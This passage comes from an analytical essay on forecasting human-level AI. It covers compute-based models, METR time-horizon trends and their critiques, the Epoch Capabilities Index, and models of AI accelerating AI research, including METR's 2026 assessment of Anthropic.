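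Alexander replied that Cotra had very little research on algorithms to choose from. The only other systematic study she knew of suggested slightly slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, so she did not ignore evidence for a faster rate. This is a good defence of one input, but it cannot show whether she would have accepted a median of 2030 if the evidence had supported it.

### Whether the brain is a useful guide

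Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is almost no guide to the amount a machine needs. He compared this to energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in such different ways.

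He argued that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI would need given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they know very little about the other two. Averaging several brain-based estimates doesn't help if they all measure the wrong thing. He also noted that forecasters tend to place AGI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 report did.

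Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report sets a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. If developers could build it by training an enormous neural network, they should manage it by about the time they can afford the training. Someone might find a cheaper design first, which would only make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky's own arguments fit this reading quite well. He was confident that a good design could use less computing than a brain, partly because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while chips can perform around a billion steps in sequence in the same time.

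The two men's real disagreement was over whether the expensive route would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-style models would stop improving at around the level one might expect of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to existing methods, refined over decades, would probably succeed. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky. But developers added reinforcement learning and written reasoning along the way, so they did not test exactly the design Yudkowsky had in mind. They have also not yet reached human-level AI by any route.

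The reply also makes the report less useful as a source of dates. An upper limit should fall later than the median, yet Cotra offered 2050 as a rough central estimate. She thought that missing data, safety testing or regulation could delay AI even after the computing became affordable, and that this roughly offset the chance that a design needing less computing would be found. Her calculation doesn't support that judgement, because it measures neither effect.

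### Later models and growth to 2030

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander reports that the same model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates. Faster growth in effective compute accounts for only part of the change. In Crox's recalculation, it moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from assuming that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a share that is much harder to measure than spending or chip prices.

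Sarma and colleagues find that models based on computing power now generally point to the 2030s. They consider computing trends one of the better signals for forecasting because the trends follow from the economics of hardware. But they recommend that independent researchers test the models as rigorously as climate models are tested.

All of these dates depend on how long the growth can last. Epoch AI concluded in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, that developers could probably overcome any shortage of computing, electricity or training data that might stop current trends before 2030. Recent chip supply is consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That estimate covers only one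 supplier's growth over one quarter, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the decade.

Growth is also uneven. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This unevenness has little effect on the crossing year, which depends only on the developer with the most computing power.

Money may run short before electricity or chips do. If the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest run would cost about $100 billion in 2030 and $240 billion in 2031. The 2031 figure is close to Cotra's limit of 1% of American GDP, about a decade earlier than she expected spending to reach it. A government or company convinced that AGI was near might spend more, but spending could not keep growing that fast for long.

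If spending then grows by only 3% a year, while a dollar buys 40% more computing each year and algorithms still improve threefold annually, a tenfold increase in effective compute would take 1.6 years instead of about one. Algorithmic progress could also slow, because many of its benefits depend on ever larger training runs. If algorithms improved by only 50% a year, the tenfold increase would take three years. Rapid growth in spending therefore raises the chance of human-level AI by the early 2030s, but if AI needs more compute than is available by then, the remaining wait could be long.

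## Extending the trend in measured AI abilities

Forecasts based on computing power depend on a guess about how much of it human-level AI will need. Forecasters can avoid that guess by measuring what AI can already do, plotting the results against time and extending the line. They most often use data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a stated probability.

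### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours.

| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four files is a shell script, a list of commands for a computer |
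| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster |

METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives unusually slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human timings.

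Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Longer tasks usually had lower success rates. To summarise this pattern, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is σ(0), which is 50%.

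The 80% horizon is the point at which the same curve crosses 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. With natural logarithms, a fivefold difference corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with that β and a two-hour horizon would have these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
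| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

The curve would reach a 99% success rate only for tasks of about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

The logistic curve is convenient, but it doesn't describe how models fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an alternative in which the chance of success halves with every fixed increase in a task's length. A model with a two-hour horizon would then have a 25% chance on a four-hour task, and its 80% horizon would be about 39 minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both curves to results on mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves gave roughly similar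 horizons and much the same ranking of models.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though it is often taken to mean that a model can work alone for that long. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

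### The trend since 2019

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizons of the leading models released between those two fall close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the horizon doubled at a steady rate. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

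They also noticed that o3 was above the trend line and that progress might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) supported this, using a test that METR had expanded to 228 tasks, with 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
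| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks account for some of the faster growth in version 1.1. They lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models hadn't changed. But growth since 2024 was faster than the long-run trend on both sets of tasks, so the new tasks can't explain all of the speed-up.

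In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts partly because of version 1.1. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. They acknowledged the trend's flaws but considered it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate programming.

By then the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. A horizon is easiest to measure when a model succeeds at some tasks and fails at many longer ones.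 If the model fails at only a handful, a different result on one or two of them can change the estimate by many hours.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models did worse on the judgement tasks. For checkable tasks, the update's main results, reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, are that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

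### From a work week to a work year

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a chosen length is

wait = d × log₂(H / h)

where d is the doubling time, h is today's horizon and H is the chosen one. A work week is 40 hours and a work year is about 2,000, so the horizon has to grow 50-fold. That takes log₂(50), or 5.6, doublings.

The table starts from November 2026. For the 80% horizon it assumes the usual fivefold difference, which puts today's figure at eight hours.

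| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, 50% success | 5.6 | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
| 2,000 hours, 80% success | 8.0 | 29 months (spring 2029) | 56 months (mid-2031) |

The dates depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If today's horizon were really 20 hours, each date would move later by one doubling time (3.6 or 7 months).

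The doubling time may also change. Kwa and colleagues expected progress to speed up if AI began to automate AI research, and to slow down if computing power grew more slowly. Growth in computing power will probably slow by the early 2030s, when companies can no longer raise spending on training so fast.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also describes an argument that doublings should get faster even without automated research, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a work year in 16 months instead of 20, and would become infinite after 36 months. Kwa and colleagues note that a true AGI could have an infinite horizon, since it might do at least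 as well as people on tasks of any length.

A reader of Todd's article replied that people don't develop in this way. A junior programmer who can complete a feature in several weeks can't necessarily plan and direct a project of a million lines of code. This seems a good reason to doubt that long projects need only more of the same skills. AI may still learn the additional skills quickly, but the time-horizon data can't show whether it will, because they include no projects of that size.

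The dates in the table are not forecasts of human-level AI. A model with a one-year horizon at 50% success would still fail at half of year-long projects, and nearly all of those projects would involve software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some other profession were a hundred times shorter than in programming, it would need 6.6 more doublings to reach the same length, or two years at the faster rate and almost four at the slower one. METR's tasks also include no physical work, which HLMI requires.

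Forecasters therefore have to decide how long a task AI must be able to do to reach the milestone they care about. Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, partly because new employees often become useful after about that long. They estimated that AI would reach this horizon in about mid-2029 on the long-run trend, or probably in 2027 on the faster one. Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years for an Automated Coder, then cut it to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The new requirement may well be better, but he didn't derive it from the trend.

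### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

METR assumes in its curve that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They let the relationship between human time and difficulty bend to fit the data, but kept its shape the same for every model.

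The relationship between a task's length and its difficulty for AI was close to a straight line over most of the range. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

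Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the bend was real by dividing the tasks into five groups, fitting their curves to four and predicting the results for the fifth. Their estimates were more accurate than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting difficulty into human time. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's scale, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of how models' overall ability at these tasks has grown, even where it gives the wrong task length.

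This helps defend the past trend, but not its extension to tasks that take a year of work. Nguyen and Fithian point out that we have no reason to expect the straight-line relationship to continue for longer tasks. If year-long projects are hardly more difficult for AI than month-long ones, the horizon could jump from a month to a year after a small improvement in the models. If they are much more difficult, the horizon could stall for years while models continue to improve.

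The human times are uncertain. METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for these problems. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because an error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR's method counts only successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are.

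The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and METR would be underestimating both the latest models' horizons and the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Outside software, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Some simple spatial reasoning problems that people can solve almost instantly are hard for AI, while AI can quickly do some work that would take a person an extremely long time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found little connection between how long tasks take people and how well AI does them when the tasks involve understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, a single time horizon is little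 help in judging which tasks AI can do.

### Tidy tasks, ordinary work and cost

METR's original tasks come with full instructions and automatic scoring, both of which ordinary work often lacks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task or a mistake uses up a limited resource. Models did worse on messier tasks than on others of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend holds under harder conditions, though it is limited because even the messier tasks could be scored automatically.

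The people METR timed were also new to each task. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it. AI succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the staff's times would predict. If that ratio holds for longer work, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might take an experienced employee two to eight hours. A one-week horizon therefore doesn't mean AI can do a week of an experienced employee's work.

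Records from inside AI companies suggest an even larger difference. Naam used benchmark scores to estimate that the leading 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

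These internal figures may make AI look worse than it is. Suppose one in four requests at a company is impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. Even a perfect worker would succeed only 75% of the time, and so would have no 80% horizon. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Impossible requests could also make progress look slow, because better models would still fail at them.

Testing models on one organisation's own work avoids some of this difficulty. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The result shows that leading models can still fall short at ordinary office work, though it relies on only one employer's standard.

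Time horizons also leave out cost, which matters for HLMI and for LEAP's definition of AGI. On short tasks, AI is now so cheap that this omission hardly affects the comparison with people. Todd estimated in 2026 that AI could do a one-hour programming task for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. Cost may matter more on longer tasks, because an agent can use a lot of computing power before it fails.

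A company could run a model several times to make up for a 50% success rate, but retrying a failed task helps less than it would if the attempts were independent. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would have an 87.5% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent attempts would have agreed in about 60%. Someone also has to work out which attempt succeeded, which could take many hours for a week-long project.

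### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score for general ability. Todd reports that it combines 37 benchmarks. An ordinary average would be misleading because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them.

The index uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to estimate the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. In a simple version,

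score = σ(s × (A − D))

where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s determines how sharply the score rises with ability. This is the same logistic function as in METR's formula. METR, however, takes a task's difficulty from human time, while the ECI works out a benchmark's difficulty from how well the models do on it.

Suppose that s is 1 and that model X scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. If X's ability is set at 0, the easy benchmark has a difficulty of −1.4 and the hard one 1.4. Models Y and Z both score 50%, but Y has taken only the hard benchmark and Z only the easy one, so Y's ability is 1.4 and Z's is −1.4. The calculation puts Y far ahead of Z even though they have never taken the same test. It also predicts that Y would score about 94% on the easy benchmark.

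The logistic function also explains why progress on a single benchmark often seems to slow as scores approach 100%. With s at 1, one more point of ability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. A model can gain as much ability as its predecessor did while its benchmark score barely rises. Combining easy and hard benchmarks lets the index keep measuring progress after models have mastered the easy ones.

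Unlike a time horizon, an ECI score has no everyday meaning. Its scale is arbitrary, with the original version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 points. No score corresponds to human-level AI, so a forecaster who extends the ECI trend has to connect it to something else, such as the time horizon.

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. If this is right, a steady rise in ability would double the time horizon at regular intervals, so a linear rise on the ECI and an exponential rise in the time horizon would reflect the same progress.

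Both trends became steeper at about the same time. According to Todd, Epoch AI believes the ECI began growing faster in early 2024. This supports METR's finding, since the ECI covers many subjects and doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks. The two measures are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models, and developers have improved those models most at programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

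The evidence for a second speed-up in 2026 is much weaker. That evidence began with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Todd notes that outside estimates put the model on the existing ECI trend, although it was well above the trend on Anthropic's own version of the index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the growth rate of this internal index has nearly doubled, for uncertain reasons.

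Converting the jump into a time horizon, Todd estimated about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated 87 hours and concluded that the jump was probably an outlier. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours includes only Todd's estimate.

METR's later results show no sign of a second speed-up either. The November update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, slightly longer than the 2.9 months (89 days) that version 1.1 gave for models released since 2024. The update used different tasks, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed.

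## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend gives a good forecast only if its causes stay much the same, and one cause of AI progress may be changing. AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Better models can do more of this work, which should produce still better models sooner. Several researchers have modelled this feedback loop. In November 2026, evidence that it was already operating at Anthropic led some well-known forecasters to move their forecasts much earlier.

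### What makes the loop speed up or fade

Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. Improving algorithms requires labour, such as thinking of ideas and writing code, and computing power for experiments to test those ideas. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

Suppose AI doubles what every researcher at a company gets done, then stops becoming more useful. Algorithms improve faster at first, but the researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and progress gradually slows to its old rate. The company is still ahead of where it would have been without AI. For progress to stay faster, AI has to keep contributing more to research.

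Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on whether each gain in ability makes the next one come sooner. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the group behind *AI 2027*, expresses this as b, the time AI takes to double its contribution to research speed divided by the time the previous doubling took. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If b is 0.7, the next two take about four months and three months, and any number of doublings would fit into 20 months, although physical limits would eventually stop the process. If b is 1.2, the tenth doubling takes more than two and a half years.

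The loop also depends on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists describe such relationships with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The simplest common version is the Cobb-Douglas function:

research speed = labour^α × compute^(1 − α)

If both inputs matter equally, α is 0.5. Increasing labour ninefold then triples research speed, even with no extra computing power, and enough labour can achieve any speed. A more general formula adds a number, the elasticity of substitution, for how easily one input can replace the other. An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function, and a lower one means that the inputs are harder to swap. The table shows research speed when only labour increases:

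| Increase in labour | Research speed, elasticity 1 | Research speed, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2× | 1.6× |
| 9× | 3× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 10× | 1.98× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding labour can at most double the speed of research, because the researchers spend their time waiting for experiments. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the same formula to study how coding combines with other research work. He wrote that nobody knows whether the two can easily replace each other, so he tested a range of values.

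### The AI Futures Model and its changing dates

The AI Futures Model simulates the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence. It has five main milestones:

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do all AI research, making human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Surpass the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and its median researcher |
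| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Surpass the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first stage runs until AI can do all the coding. In the December 2025 version, the forecasters extended METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute this would take. They allowed the trend to accelerate or slow down, since growth in computing power and staff may slow, AI may speed up research, and longer tasks may become easier to master.

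The second stage ends with SAR. Coding is no longer the main obstacle by then, so progress depends more on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third stage, AI does all the research. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until the company gets more computing power.

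Only some of the inputs rest on data, and the group calls the rest "intuitive guesses". With Eli Lifland's median inputs, b is about 1.2 if only research taste improves, so the loop would fade. But in 38% of his simulations the doublings got faster. Allowing for factors outside the model, such as AI that designs better chips, he estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three years.

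The forecasts behind *AI 2027* used an older model and a slightly different coding milestone, the "superhuman coder". With Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before it can do all the coding. Including the computing power needed for experiments, which the old model left out, added about a year. Slower expected growth in staff and computing power added about another year, and new estimates of the time-horizon trend accounted for most of the rest.

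Some of this change came from correcting mistakes. In the old model, AI that doubled research productivity would double the rate of progress permanently, because the model did not allow for ideas becoming harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI would help. The later dates are therefore due more to correcting errors in modelling the feedback loop than to disappointing progress in AI.

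In 2026 the dates moved earlier again:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues were responding mainly to faster growth in time horizons. They also noted that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

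By August they were looking for something better than time horizons to extend, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland and colleagues preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extended the uplift minus 1:

wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide and d is the time the uplift minus 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. That date depends heavily on u. It would be September 2027 if u were 4, the typical uplift that Anthropic's staff had reported in April, and May 2029 if u were 1.2.

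The group was encouraged that time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates. The group's forecasts had changed only slightly since April. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until August 2026, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research came mostly from surveys and AI companies' own statements. That month, Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks there. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

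In conclusions published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. METR estimated that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies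 do.

The data could also fit a single jump followed by a smaller speed-up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Claude Mythos and growth 1.63 times as fast afterwards, and found that it fitted quite well. This matters because a steeper trend could continue, but a jump caused by one unusually large model may not recur. On the public models alone, a jump with no later speed-up is a reasonable reading, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule it out.

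An acceleration in AI progress doesn't show that AI caused it, because a new training method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through problems in steps. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

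Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. According to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that it had relied on hidden evidence, some of which had several plausible interpretations.

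Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

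The factor of 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where progress has doubled and AI automation could plausibly be the reason. The company has conflicting interests in being seen to cross that threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be advancing quickly. But its head, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and crossing the threshold would strengthen demands that Anthropic slow down first.

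### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling overall progress would require much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the required increase in three steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Suppose that in a normal year better algorithms double effective compute once and larger training runs double it once more. Twice the usual pace would be four doublings a year. Training runs would still provide only one, so algorithms would have to provide three, which is three times their usual rate. If algorithms normally provided two doublings out of three, they would have to provide five out of six, or 2.5 times their usual rate. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 because the speed-up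 and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step separates labour from the computing power used for experiments. Cotra assumed that research speed is a Cobb-Douglas function of the two, with equal weights. Speeding up research through labour alone then requires multiplying labour by the square of the speed-up, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

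The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that research staff had been growing by 50% a year and computing power for experiments had been tripling, and that this was just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. Together they multiplied research inputs by 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, each year. For algorithms to keep improving twice as fast, research inputs must grow by 4.5 squared, or about 20-fold, each year. Staff and computing power still supply a factor of 4.5, so AI has to supply the other factor of 4.5. A labour uplift of 4 would therefore have to reach 8.5 after six months and 18 after a year just to maintain the faster rate.

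Cotra herself estimated that Anthropic's current labour uplift would need to be about 10, though she thought a much higher or lower figure was plausible. She compared an uplift of 10 to each researcher having ten working days for every day that passes in the rest of the world. This is a bigger change than giving each researcher nine assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

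The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. The table repeats the first two steps for other values, assuming that algorithms normally provide between half and two thirds of progress and that AI caused the whole speed-up:

| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.45× to 1.6× | 2 to 2.6 |
| 1.4× | 1.6× to 1.8× | 2.6 to 3.2 |
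| 2× | 2.5× to 3× | 6 to 9 |
| 3× | 4× to 5× | 16 to 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3, so on the same assumptions the starting uplift could be anywhere from about 2 to 25. If labour is a poor substitute for computing power, with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, so something else would have to explain part of the acceleration.

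Cotra found some support for her figure in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12. However, people are poor judges of this. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2026) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. Kwa recalls that the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. METR believes AI has since become a real help, but it could no longer measure the effect well because many programmers were unwilling to work without AI, and some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

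Even accurate reports of how much AI speeds up work can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked separately about speed and the value of their work, because AI often leads people to do extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the wording of its April survey and how long staff had spent answering. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the reported 4x uplift was a careful estimate or a quick impression.

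Kwa tried to avoid relying on such reports by starting from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, each of Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.8. The estimate barely changes if coding and other work are moderately easier or harder to substitute for each other. AI may write longer programs than people do for the same purpose. After allowing for that and for AI helping less with important code, Kwa estimated an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.

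These figures are far below 10, but they cover an earlier period and leave out any help with ideas, writing or analysis. In July, Kwa expected research speed to double at a labour uplift of about 3.5, slightly below Cotra's range of 4 to 9. He gave labour a little more weight than she did, and he estimated only the speed of research, while she also allowed for progress from larger training runs.

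### The forecasts of November 2026

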